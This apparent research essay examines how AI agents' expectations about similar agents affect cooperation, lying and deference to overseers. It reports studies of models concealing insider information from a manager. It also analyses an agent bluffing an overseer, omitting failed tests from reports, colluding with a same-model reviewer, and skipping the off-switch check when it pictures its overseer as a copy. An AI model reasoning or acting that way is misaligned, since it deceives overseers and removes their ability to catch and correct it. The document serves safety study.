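If an agent expects another AI to choose as it does, that expectation can change what the agent ought to do. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each decide, without talking, whether to cooperate or defect. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, give the traditional payoffs:

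| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| The agent defects | 5 | 1 |

Defecting earns the agent more whatever the other player does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. But if both players reason this way, each gets 1 when they could have had 3 by cooperating.

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the other player is an exact copy of the agent and faces the same choice with the same information. Both twins reason the same way and make the same choice, so they get 3 points each if they cooperate or 1 point each if they defect. Douglas Hofstadter argued in his 1985 book *Metamagical Themas* that such players should cooperate. He used the term superrationality for the idea that players who know they will reach the same answer should pick the answer that is best if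 everyone gives it.

Evidential decision theory supports cooperating with a twin. It recommends the action with the highest expected payoff given that the agent takes it, and an agent's cooperation is excellent evidence that its twin is cooperating too. Causal decision theory counts only what an action brings about, and the agent's choice doesn't affect its twin's. It therefore recommends defecting, which gives the agent a higher payoff whatever the twin chooses.

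Defenders of the evidential theory point out that twins who follow it end up with more points. A causal theorist can reply that each of those twins got her 3 points only because the other cooperated, and would have had 5 by defecting. Evidential theorists answer that no exact twin has ever defected alone. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* traces the dispute to a technical requirement that the columns of a table like the one above be independent of the agent's action. The two theories differ on whether this means causal or probabilistic independence. With a twin, the columns are causally but not probabilistically independent of the action.

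### How likely does a match have to be?

Two AI systems that meet will often be similar without being identical. Let p be the probability that the other player makes the same choice as the agent, whichever choice that is. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 3p. Defecting pays 1 if the choices match and 5 if they don't, so evidential reasoning favours cooperation when

3p > 5(1 − p) + p

Cooperating has the higher expected value when p > 5/7, or about 71%. If p is 0.9, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4. A causal reasoner still defects, whatever p is.

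An agent that projects its own choice onto others in effect assigns a value to p. Dawes's calculation gives 2/3 for someone who knows only her own choice. This is just below 5/7, so an evidential reasoner with these payoffs needs further reason to think the other player is like her before she cooperates.

Exact copies can also differ, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. Suppose both copies cooperate with probability r. An agent that already knows r learns nothing more about its twin from its own random draw. If r is 0.9, cooperating has an expected payoff of 2.7 and defecting 4.6, so even an evidential reasoner would want to defect. The case for cooperating returns if the agent's reasoning sets r for both copies. Each copy then expects

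3r² + 5r(1 − r) + (1 − r)² = 1 + 3r − r²

which rises all the way to r = 1. The argument for cooperation is therefore about the reasoning the copies share, and it doesn't carry over to a random draw made after that reasoning is done.

### Playing against one's own name

*The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) tested whether a model cooperates more when it is told that it is playing against itself. The models played a public goods game with 20 rounds. In each round, two players receive 10 points each and decide how many to put in a common pot. The experimenters multiply the pot by 1.6 and split it equally, so each point contributed returns 0.8 points to each player. A player therefore loses 0.2 points on each point they contribute, but if both contribute everything, they get 16 points each instead of the 10 they would have if neither contributed.

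GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3 235B. In half the games, the prompt described the opponent as "another AI agent". In the other half, it gave the model's own name, which was false. Some prompts also told the model to put collective welfare first or to maximise its own payoff. The table shows how much the model's own name changed its average contribution when both players had the same kind of instruction:

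| | Put collective welfare first | Rules only | Maximise own payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +0.5 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +0.5 | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +0.2 | +2.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.8 | +0.1 | +2.6 |

Contributions rose among players told to be selfish and fell among players told to be generous. If the models had projected their instructions onto the copy, contributions should have moved the other way, because a model told to be selfish has no reason to trust a copy with the same instructions. Superrationality fits the selfish players better, but it can't explain why the generous ones gave less. Long and Teplica suspect that the models drew on knowledge of their own capabilities, since some mentioned that both players had similar reasoning abilities.

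For every model except Llama 4, the opponent's name changed contributions by two to three points in the first round, before either player had seen the other act, so the effect did not depend on how the game went. However, it was highly sensitive to the prompt. When Long and Teplica reworded the instructions, stopped repeating the opponent's name every round and no longer asked for reasoning, nearly all the differences shrank to less than a point. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 now mostly contributed less when the opponent had their own name, and the large increase among their selfish players had almost disappeared.

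In a third experiment, each model actually played in a group of four copies of itself, all with identical instructions. When told to put collective welfare first, Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more if it knew it was playing with copies, and Llama 4 contributed up to 1.5 points more. When told to be selfish, Llama 4 stopped contributing earlier if it knew. Qwen3 contributed more under both instructions when it knew, though only in the first five rounds under the collective one. GPT-4o showed no significant change.

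These experiments don't establish that the models thought they were facing copies. A model told that it is playing GPT-4o can recognize its opponent as a copy only if it knows that it is GPT-4o itself, and in one game Claude Sonnet 4 took its own name as a sign that it was playing some other AI. It also grew suspicious of the repeated announcements, complaining in one game of a "SEVENTH reminder". The experiments had no condition that named a different model, so some of the effect may come from naming the opponent at all.

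### A similarity score

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, avoided the problem of names by stating the similarity outright. They told nine models how similar the other agent's decision-making was to their own, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points, and that both agents had seen this figure. Each model made each decision ten times. Their prisoner's dilemma had payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

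With no mention of similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. The score changed this for most of them:

| Model | Response to a rising similarity score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Always defected at 0%, always cooperated by somewhere between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated most at 80% similarity (70% of the time), then fell back to 0% |
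| GPT-4o | Chose largely at random, cooperating slightly more as the score rose |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Always defected |

The six models in the first row mostly calculated their answers. They took the score, s, as the chance that the other agent would copy their choice, and assumed that otherwise it would play the standard strategy and defect. Cooperating is then worth 2s, and defecting is worth 1 because the other agent defects whether it copies or not. The models should therefore switch to cooperating when s passes 50%, and Gemini switched sharply there when it had plenty of room to reason.

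This calculation favours cooperation more than the one that gave 5/7. If s were the chance of making the same choice, as p was, a defector would sometimes face a cooperating agent, and the threshold in this game would be 75%. With the traditional payoffs, reading the score as a chance of copying lowers the threshold from 71% to 33%. So at a score of 60%, the two readings of "similar" lead to opposite recommendations, and it isn't clear from the prompt which reading is right.

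The models' behaviour also matched the formula when the payoffs changed. When Kundu and colleagues raised the reward for mutual cooperation from 2 to 5, and the reward for defecting against a cooperator from 3 to 6, the calculated threshold fell to 20%. With rewards of 10 and 11, it fell to 10%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma almost always cooperated once the score reached somewhere between 10% and 30%. Multiplying all the payoffs by the same number made no real difference, as the formula predicts.

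A separate model then sorted the reasons the players gave. Maximising one's own payoff was an important reason at every score and for every model tested. Superrational reasoning became more common as the score rose, reaching up to 96% of cases, while concern for the combined payoff was rare. If the written reasoning reflects how the models decided, they cooperated because they expected it to raise their own payoffs, and believing they faced a copy did not make them care more about the other player's payoff.

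### Two models that did not respond

GPT-5.4 mini's refusal to cooperate shows that a model can expect the other agent to make the same choice and still defect. Told that the other agent was 100% similar, it reasoned that defecting was the better choice for each player, that both would see this, and that both would therefore defect. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same argument at 100% similarity. Both models worked out their own choice first, then used that reasoning to predict the other agent's choice. Their prediction would have been right if they had faced a copy.

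A superrational player first compares what would happen if both agents cooperated with what would happen if both defected, and then chooses. Self-projection can therefore lead to either cooperation or defection, depending on whether the agent treats its own choice as settled when it predicts the other's.

Wording also affected cooperation. When Kundu and colleagues described the same scores as percentages of difference, Gemma cooperated only at 0% different, and Claude Haiku 4.5 never did. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, although they could hardly have calculated an expected payoff from that.

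### More players and other games

The other four games show the limits of the effect. In a public goods game with three players, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated at most 42% of the time, and Gemma cooperated only when the similarity score was 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 never cooperated. Only Gemini cooperated at high rates, starting at a score of 60%. If the two other players each independently copy the agent half the time, the chance that both do is 25%.

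In the stag hunt, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but a hunter who tries alone gets nothing, while a hare is a safe catch. Models usually chose the stag when given no similarity score, and a low score made them more cautious. In chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Gemma swerved every time at most of the similarity scores but went straight every time at 0%, reasoning that a completely different driver would not make the same move. This treats "0% similar" as "opposite", a third interpretation of "similar".

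The remaining game, the traveller's dilemma, is a price war with four possible prices. GPT-5.4 mini's choices again did not depend on the score, although it often picked a price that would only slightly undercut its rival instead of the lowest one.

### Where the number comes from

A real agent would need someone to measure its similarity to others. Kundu and colleagues proposed using benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. They chose seven existing ones, covering topics such as expert knowledge, moral dilemmas, personality and everyday interests, and added three of their own. Two of these compared random coin tosses or die rolls, which don't help predict how an agent will behave.

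The choice of benchmark behind the score hardly affected how the models responded. Of the five models in this part of the study, only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised the random scores as noise, but they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. Gemini and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to scores based on coin tosses much as they did to other scores.

The researchers next computed real scores for pairs of models on 150 questions from each of four benchmarks. One method usually took the share of answers on which the two models agreed. In the other, a model read its partner's answers and explanations and judged how similar the partner was, without seeing its own answers. The models then played the prisoner's dilemma knowing only the resulting score. Mutual defection pays 1 and mutual cooperation 2, and the average payoffs were:

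| Benchmark | Score from the formula | Score judged by the models |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 1.02 | 1.62 |
| Newcomb-like problems | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Personality | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Moral choices | 1.73 | 1.73 |

On the expert questions, the models' answers differed so much that the computed scores led to almost constant defection. When the models rated their similarity themselves, they gave high ratings and mostly cooperated. Their ratings also depended more on which model was judging than on which was being judged. This resembles the false consensus effect, though two models can reason alike and still reach different answers to a hard question. Neither kind of score measures whether the partner will cooperate, which is what matters here. For example, Gemini and GPT-5.4 mini can agree about ethics, but one cooperates at high scores and the other never does.

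### Making similarity a reason for everyone

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, showed how a similarity signal can support cooperation without assuming either evidential or causal decision theory. They treated the agents' designers as the ones making the decision. Each designer submits a policy, and before playing, each policy receives a number that reflects how different the two policies are. A designer who makes her agent less cooperative also makes it more different from the other agent, which can respond to that difference.

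In their example, mutual cooperation pays 3, mutual defection 1, and defecting against a cooperator 4, which leaves the cooperator with 0. Each designer chooses only a threshold θ, and her agent cooperates if the difference it perceives is at most θ. The perceived difference is

|θ₁ − θ₂| + Z

where Z is random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent. If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate.

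Suppose the first designer lowers her threshold to 0.75. The actual difference becomes 0.25. Her agent now cooperates only if its noise is at most 0.5, so it defects half the time. The other agent cooperates if its noise is at most 0.75, so it defects a quarter of the time. In this game, defecting gives a player 1 more point and the other player 3 fewer. The first designer therefore gains 0.5 from her own agent's defections and loses 0.75 from the other agent's, so her expected payoff drops from 3 to 2.75. Any other cut also leaves her worse off, so neither designer has a reason to change her threshold, and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in the ordinary sense.

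Oesterheld and colleagues also proved that, for any outcome that gives each player more than the other could limit them to, some measure of difference between the players makes that outcome an equilibrium. Full access to each other's code allows the same range of outcomes, although the code reveals far more than a single number does. The oldest program that uses such access cooperates only if the other program is identical to itself.

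The equilibrium depends on a signal that changes when an agent's policy changes. The similarity scores in Kundu and colleagues' prompts were fixed, so a designer could have gained by switching to an agent that always defects while keeping the same score. Their experiment shows that models respond to claims of similarity, but not that this response would last among people who could gain by exploiting it.

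Neural networks don't easily learn this kind of cooperation. Oesterheld and colleagues trained small networks on a more complicated version of the dilemma, in which full cooperation scores −1 and full defection −5. When two randomly initialised networks took turns learning to respond to each other, all 26 runs ended close to full defection. When the researchers first trained each network to do well against both copies of itself and random opponents, 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation, with an average score of about −2.8 across all 28. These networks had cooperated almost fully at first, but cooperated less as they trained against each other.

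### What models say about Newcomb's problem

The philosophical version of the prisoner's dilemma is Newcomb's problem. A player can take only a closed box, or take it along with an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected her to take only that box, and nothing if it expected her to take both. Causal decision theory favors taking both, since her choice can't change what is in the closed box, while evidential decision theory favors taking only the closed box. Philosophers noticed in the 1970s that playing the prisoner's dilemma against a similar player is much the same problem, with the other player's choice in place of the prediction.

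Language models now understand decision problems involving copies very well. The research group Epoch AI describes DTBench as a test with 407 questions that have correct answers and 130 about which decision theory a model favours. The first set covers situations where an agent's decision is informative about agents like it. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 got 98% of these right, while guessing would score 40%. A capable model that fails to cooperate with a copy is therefore unlikely to have misunderstood the situation.

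Models also tend to favour theories that recommend cooperation. The informal survey *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder*, from early 2026, found that the leading models all take only the closed box. The LessWrong post *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred functional decision theory in 100 out of 100 answers. Under that theory, an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of a procedure that its copies also run.

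The post's main experiment shows that training can change these views. Kimi K2.6 played games with another instance of itself in which cooperating took 1 point from it and gave the other instance 2. At first, it often rejected the standard argument for defecting, concluding that it was in effect choosing for both of them. The training then compared 16 of Kimi's answers at a time and reinforced those that scored well relative to the others.

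If 8 of the 16 answers cooperate, a cooperating answer scores −1 + 2 × 7/15 on average, or about −0.07, while a defecting one scores 2 × 8/15, or about 1.07. Defecting always scores higher than cooperating within a group, even though each answer earns 1 point if all cooperate and nothing if all defect, so the training pushed Kimi towards defection. After training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct. It also said that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational 18 of the 20 times it was asked, compared with none before training.

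So an agent can train only with copies of itself and still learn to treat their choices as independent of its own. According to the post, developers are very unlikely to train a commercial model on this exact game, but other multi-agent training could have a similar but weaker effect.

### Cooperation, exploitation and collusion

Two agents that correctly recognise they are alike can avoid mutual defection without messages or contracts, and they may not even need a similarity score. Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) report in *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* that agents built on large pretrained models settle into stable cooperation in simple dilemmas when they plan optimally. In their theory, such an agent is uncertain about its own decision procedure, infers whether its partner behaves similarly, and takes its own inclination to cooperate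 as evidence that the partner will cooperate too. Many agents already run on the same few models, so encounters between similar agents should be common.

An agent that wrongly believes its partner is similar can be exploited. With the traditional payoffs, an agent that thinks a match is 90% likely expects 2.7 points from cooperating. Against an impostor that always defects, it gets 0 and the impostor gets 5. Some models respond even to coin tosses, so an impostor might need only a convincing number. Kundu and colleagues warn that people could use fabricated scores to manipulate agents. Honest mistakes carry the same risk, because models readily judged one another to be similar.

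Cooperation can also harm people outside the game. In the story that gives the prisoner's dilemma its name, the prisoners cooperate by refusing to testify against each other, and the police lose their case. In the traveller's dilemma, the two sellers do best when both keep the price at $5, but competition would drive it down to $2. If they recognise each other as copies and hold the price at $5, economists studying the game would record this as cooperation, even though customers would pay more than twice as much.

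If AI agents cooperate with similar agents and defect against others, people are especially likely to miss out on the benefits of that cooperation. Agents trained with copies already have trouble coordinating with people, and such a policy would add a conflict of interest. For example, if a coding agent and its reviewer run on the same model, whoever relies on the review would be the outsider.

The argument from similarity is harder to apply to that case, though. Twins in a prisoner's dilemma face the same decision, whereas a coding agent decides what to submit and a reviewer decides what to approve. The agent could treat its choice as evidence about the reviewer's only if it had some idea of which approval corresponds to which submission. A shared plan such as "overlook small faults in each other's work" would give it that, particularly if the two agents regularly swapped roles. None of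 the games above gave one player authority over the other, so their results don't show whether models would reason this way about an overseer.

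## How does self-projection affect lying and honesty?

A lie works only on a listener who doesn't know what the liar knows. Someone who assumes that others can see everything she sees has no reason to lie. *Understanding Large Language Models* cites a 1983 argument from developmental psychology that a deceiver has to understand that other people can be wrong, because her plan depends on the listener's false belief. According to the review *The Role of Cognition in Dishonest Behavior*, she must also work out what the listener already knows.

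Experiments with children support this. *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (2015) reports that three-year-olds who had been unable to lie began to deceive consistently after training in concepts such as knowing and believing, and the effect lasted more than a month. A comparison group taught about physical concepts lied significantly less. In *Advanced theory of mind and children's prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied 66 nine- and ten-year-olds who had not told the polite lie of pretending to like a disappointing present. About half then had four weekly lessons on what characters in stories think. Those children became more likely than the rest to tell the polite lie, though the difference had faded six months later.

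Lying may depend on a sense of who has had the chance to learn what. Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, tested 97 Chinese children three times, starting when they were almost four. The children's understanding of who has access to knowledge predicted how their lying developed, but their performance on false-belief questions did not. A better model of other people can therefore make someone less honest, much as a better model of human opponents made Leela more effective at setting traps.

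### A bluffing game

Suppose an agent can tell the truth, which pays 0, or bluff. A bluff pays 1 if the listener believes it and costs 3 if she catches it. If q is the chance that she catches it, the expected payoff from bluffing is

(1 − q) · 1 − q · 3 = 1 − 4q

which is positive only when q is below 25%. The agent doesn't know q and has to estimate it from its model of the listener.

If an agent gains 1 from a successful bluff and loses 3 when caught, then bluffing an overseer who knows little about the subject and would catch it 10% of the time gains it 0.6 on average. But an agent that assumes she knows everything it knows expects to be caught every time, so it mistakenly tells the truth. The agent can also err in the other direction if the bluff rests on a forged document and the overseer is an expert who would spot the forgery 60% of the time. The agent sees nothing wrong with the document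 and assumes she won't either, so it bluffs, expecting to gain 1, and loses 1.4 on average.

| What the agent projects | True chance of getting caught | Agent's estimate | What it does | What it would do with the right estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its knowledge | 10% | 100% | Tells the truth | Bluffs |
| Its blind spots | 60% | 0% | Bluffs | Tells the truth |

Correcting the agent's picture of the listener therefore makes it less honest in the first case and more honest in the second.

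Partial projection can have the same effect. Suppose the agent's estimate is a weighted average, with weight w on what it would notice itself and 1 − w on the true chance. In the first case the estimate is w + 0.1(1 − w), which exceeds 25% once w is above about 17%. In the second it is 0.6(1 − w), which falls below 25% only when w is above about 58%. With these numbers, a slight tendency to project knowledge prevents a profitable lie, but only a strong tendency to project blind spots causes a foolish one.

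People seem prone to the first error. *The illusion of transparency* (1998) reports that liars overestimate how easily others can detect their lies. Its explanation is that people start from their own experience, in which the lie is obvious, and don't adjust enough for others not sharing that experience.

An AI system that is honest only because it overestimates its overseer would not be very trustworthy, since it could stop being honest if it learned more about her. A system that projects its own knowledge onto its overseer can also mislead her without lying, as when it leaves a failed test out of its report because it assumes she already knows about it.

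Aoshima and Akiyama (2025), in *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, propose measuring theory of mind as part of safety testing. They found that reading comprehension had improved across a series of open-weight models, but theory of mind had not improved as much. The bluffing game implies that a safety tester would want to know both the size and direction of a model's errors about its overseer.

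### Lying to someone who already knows

In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) tested whether two open-weight language models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, lie less when the listener knows the truth. Each model played Alpha, an automated trader that receives a secret tip about a merger and trades on it. Someone then asks Alpha whether it had non-public information before the announcement. Alpha's manager, Amy, already knows about the tip in one version, while in the other she knows only what is in Alpha's report.

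Shkolnikov compared the scores the models gave to the truthful and false answers before picking a word, so random sampling couldn't affect the result. With no money at stake either way, Gemma's preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher when Amy didn't know than when she did, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. The effect was much larger with positively framed questions (59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen) than with negatively framed ones (8 points and 1 point).

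Neither model was projecting completely, because a model that attributed all its own knowledge to Amy would have treated the two versions alike. But the prompt stated what Amy knew, whereas an agent at work would have to infer what its reviewer knows.

### Training a model to treat others like itself

Researchers at the company AE Studio have tried to make models more honest. Their *Self-Other Overlap* proposes training a model until its internal representations are similar when it reasons about itself and about others. The inspiration comes from neuroscience findings that extraordinarily altruistic people show more overlap between their neural responses to their own distress and to other people's, while people with psychopathic traits show less.

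*Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on three language models. In the main scenario, the model is in a house with a burglar called Bob. One room contains a cheap object, such as a plastic fork, and another contains an expensive one, such as an espresso machine. Only the model knows which room holds which object. The prompt tells the model that it wants to steal the expensive object and keep it from others, and that Bob wants it too. When Bob asks where it is, the model recommends a room. Recommending the room with the cheap object counts as deception.

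The training uses pairs of unfinished sentences. In one, the model has the goal of stealing an item and needs to suggest a room to itself. The other is the same except that Bob has the goal and the suggestion is for Bob. The model processes both, and the researchers record its activations, the numbers that pass through its network, at one chosen layer. Training then reduces the mean squared difference between them:

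L = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ(self) − aᵢ(other))²

where aᵢ is one of the n activations. Nothing in this quantity rewards an honest answer. The hope is that a model which would send itself to the espresso machine will send Bob there too, if its network processes his request as it would its own.

Carauleanu and colleagues trained each model five times from different random starting points and tested every result on 250 versions of the scenario, using objects and rooms that had not appeared in training. They measured general ability with MT-Bench, a test of chat performance scored out of 10.

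| | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 27B | CalmeRys 78B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers before training | 73.6% | 100% | 100% |
| With a request to be honest to Bob | 73.2% | 100% | 100% |
| After overlap training | 17.3% | 9.4% | 2.7% |
| MT-Bench before training | 7.26 | 8.81 | 8.96 |
| MT-Bench after training | 7.30 | 8.40 | 8.50 |

The training removed most of the deception, while asking the models to be honest barely reduced it. The two larger models lost between 0.4 and 0.5 points of general ability, a modest drop but more than chance variation between training runs would explain.

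It is less clear that overlap caused the improvement. Training reduced Gemma's deception by over 90 points, but its activations for self and other were no closer on average in its multilayer perceptron layers. Carauleanu and colleagues then checked the attention layers, where the average difference had fallen from 11 to 7.7. Some of the trained models' explanations were also odd. Mistral apparently changed its answer without acquiring a reason for the change. In an example from Carauleanu and colleagues' earlier workshop version, it honestly pointed Bob to the dining room but added that the plastic fork in the bedroom was "a decoy to mislead others".

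### Other scenarios

The researchers also reworded the scenario in seven ways, for instance by renaming the burglar or replacing "steal" with "want". Two further scenarios changed the story, to a treasure hunt and to an escape room with a hidden key. The table shows the percentage of deceptive answers before and after training:

| | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 27B | CalmeRys 78B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven rewordings (average) | 56.7 → 12.4 | 98.4 → 9.9 | 100 → 0.8 |
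| Treasure hunt | 100 → 99.7 | 100 → 0 | 99.6 → 0 |
| Escape room | 98.8 → 59.2 | 98.8 → 6.6 | 100 → 0.5 |

Honesty carried over almost completely in the larger models but poorly in Mistral. The workshop version, which matched the model's output probabilities instead of its internal activations, had the opposite pattern for Mistral. Deception fell from 98% to 58% in the treasure hunt but only from 100% to 95% in the escape room. So how far the training generalises in a small model seems to depend on details of the method.

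In all these scenarios, the honest answer is the room with the model's own target, so a model that had merely learned to name that room would look just as honest. Carauleanu and colleagues could rule this out with a version in which Bob wants the plastic fork and asks where it is.

They also tried the method on small agents trained by reinforcement learning. A blue agent and a red agent move around a plane with two landmarks. Both try to reach the real goal, but only blue is told which landmark it is, so red follows blue. In the deceptive version, blue also earns a reward when red is near the fake landmark, and it learns to lead red there before heading for the goal.

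"Self" means an observation in which red is out of sight, and "other" means the same observation edited so that red is nearby. The loss makes blue's activations in the two cases more similar, and a second term keeps blue's movements close to those of the original deceptive agent. After 10,000 more episodes, with the reward for deceiving still in place, blue behaved much more like an agent that had never had that reward.

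The researchers correctly describe this as reduced deception, but blue may have become honest by ignoring red. A network that responds the same way whether or not red is present can't lure red anywhere. The honest agent has no need to keep track of red, which would also explain why average overlap distinguished the original honest agents from the deceptive ones with 100% accuracy, given at least 500 episodes.

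### Objections to overlap training

A system that can't tell itself from others would be useless for most work and would make the same errors that spoiled the predictions about Mary and the mouldy crisps. Carauleanu and colleagues reply that they changed only one layer's activations and used prompts specific to the task. To check for damage, they told each model that it and Bob had seen the same object in different places, then asked where Bob thought it was. Mistral and Gemma still answered correctly every time, and CalmeRys did so 95% of the time. This is reassuring for simple cases, but CalmeRys, the most honest of the three after training, was also the only one to lose accuracy. The researchers expect larger experiments to add a term to the loss that protects useful distinctions, like the one in the landmark game.

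The loss is also symmetric, so it falls just as much if the model's handling of itself moves towards its handling of Bob. A model could therefore lower it by giving itself bad directions. Carauleanu and colleagues acknowledge that a model might become incoherent on the training prompts, but they think that pressure to perform well would discourage this and that more varied prompts would help. They think the same pressure would discourage a model from deceiving itself as well as others, since false beliefs would hurt its performance.

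The "you" in the prompts is a character who wants to steal an espresso machine, and that character may have little to do with how the model represents itself as an AI system. AE Studio concedes that getting such words to trigger the right self-model is an open problem, and Carauleanu and colleagues suggest using the markers for the assistant's and the user's turns instead. Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, make the same criticism, calling the method "primarily intuition-driven" because it depends on finding the representations of self and other correctly. Their alternative starts from a trained agent's own dynamics and adjusts them to fit another agent's observed behaviour. In a small grid world, it learned to imitate an agent with a different goal despite a decoy that moved at random, but they haven't yet tested it on deception.

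Critics also doubt that the effect would last. Suppose overlap leads an agent to expect a reward of 2 whenever someone else gets what she wants. If the agent receives nothing and each experience corrects half of the error, the expectation falls to 1, then 0.5, then 0.25. Defenders answer that people don't fully unlearn empathy, so other incentives must sustain it, but they admit that they don't know how the brain does this. The landmark game doesn't settle whether the effect would last, because training applied the overlap loss for as long as it rewarded deception.

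A more capable system might deliberately undo the training. It would know that it is not Bob, and on reflection it might decide that treating him as itself doesn't serve its goals. Defenders point out that this objection applies to any training method, and that overlap training at least doesn't reward a model for merely appearing honest. Both points are fair, but they don't show whether overlap would survive such reflection any better than other trained habits. Carauleanu and colleagues list as future work tests on models that conceal their intentions over long periods.

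No independent group appears to have published an attempt to replicate the results. The three models are several generations old, and the scenarios are simple, as the researchers acknowledge.

### Do models' real lies involve projection?

Researchers have hardly measured how self-projection affects lying and honesty. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) gives seven ratings to studies of strategic deception, more than for any other property it covers. None is higher than "weakly plausible", partly because most of the studies prompted or strongly guided the model towards deceiving. According to the review, none of the studies adequately separates strategic reasoning from learned conversational patterns. They can therefore hardly show what a model's strategy assumed about its listener.

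Shkolnikov's experiments illustrate how much a prompt can contribute to concealment. In one version, the models were told to protect the gains from the trade and warned that admitting the tip would forfeit them. Another version also spelled out the lie to tell, which raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. A model that follows such a script may never estimate its chances of getting caught, in which case self-projection has no estimate to distort.

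Researchers could adapt the test with two coding agents that differ in their taste for risk, so that the agents differ in what they can detect instead. They would train one copy to spot a certain kind of bug and the other to miss it, then tell both that their code contains such a bug and that the same reviewer will check it. If the copy that can spot the bug thinks the reviewer is more likely to find it, and hides it less often than the other copy does, its honesty depends partly on projection.

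The experimenters would have to ask the agent whether it expects to get away with hiding the bug before it decides whether to hide it. In another of Shkolnikov's experiments, models secretly "chose" one of ten options and replied only "DONE". Every run was identical up to that point, so the models could not yet have settled on a particular option. When asked later, they named one, and their explanations fitted whichever option they had named. An agent that explains after a lie why it expected to get away with it could be making up that expectation in the same way.

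## Would an AI defer to a human overseer it regards as a copy of itself?

An agent may be able to choose what to tell its overseer, and also whether she gets to decide at all. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the standard mathematical model of this second choice.

A robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, which bypasses the human and may mean disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can announce the action and wait for the human to either allow the action or switch the robot off. Let U be what the action is worth to the human. The payoff is U if the action goes ahead and 0 if the robot is off. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the human, but it doesn't know U. She can't write down her preferences for it, but she can tell whether she wants the action when she sees it proposed.

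Suppose the human is rational, meaning that she allows the action exactly when U is at least 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is then never worse than the other two options, and is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. She stops the robot only when the action would be bad for her, so a robot that wants what is best for her loses nothing by letting her decide, and her decision gives it information about U.

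That incentive disappears if her decision is unrelated to U, because the robot then learns nothing about U by waiting for it. A robot might treat her as a chance event that permits the action with some fixed probability. Waiting is then worth between 0 and the average value of U, and the robot can do at least as well by acting or by switching itself off.

### What asking is worth

Suppose an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If the AI acts alone, the average payoff is

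0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

A fully informed human blocks the action whenever it is bad, so deferring to her yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

If the AI imagines its overseer as a copy with the same beliefs, the copy also thinks the action is probably good, so it approves every time, including the 40% of cases in which the action is bad. Deferring therefore yields 2, the same as acting alone. If asking has any downside, such as a short delay, the AI does better not to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't discuss overseers imagined as copies, so this is an inference from their model, but it takes only a short step. Their result depends on the human's decision carrying information about U, and a copy's decision carries none that the AI lacks.

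Real overseers are usually somewhere in between. Let r be the share of cases in which the overseer decides correctly, by approving a good action or blocking a bad one. Deferring then yields

10r − 4

which beats acting alone only when r is above 0.6.

| How the AI pictures its overseer | r | Value of deferring | Gain over acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully informed | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Right nine times in ten | 0.9 | 5 | 3 |
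| A copy with the same beliefs | 0.6 | 2 | 0 |
| Decides by tossing a coin | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |

The copy is right 60% of the time because it always approves and 60% of the actions are good. If the AI is more than 50% confident that an action is good, deferring helps only when r, the overseer's probability of being right, exceeds that confidence. An AI that is 95% confident would gain only 0.5 from deferring to an infallible overseer.

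Even partial projection can stop an AI from asking. Suppose the overseer is right 90% of the time, but the AI's estimate of her accuracy, r, gives 80% weight to its own accuracy of 60% and 20% weight to her true accuracy. It then estimates r as 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66, and expects to gain 0.6 by asking when the real gain is 3. If asking also reduces the payoff by 1, the AI acts alone and does 2 worse on average than if it had asked.

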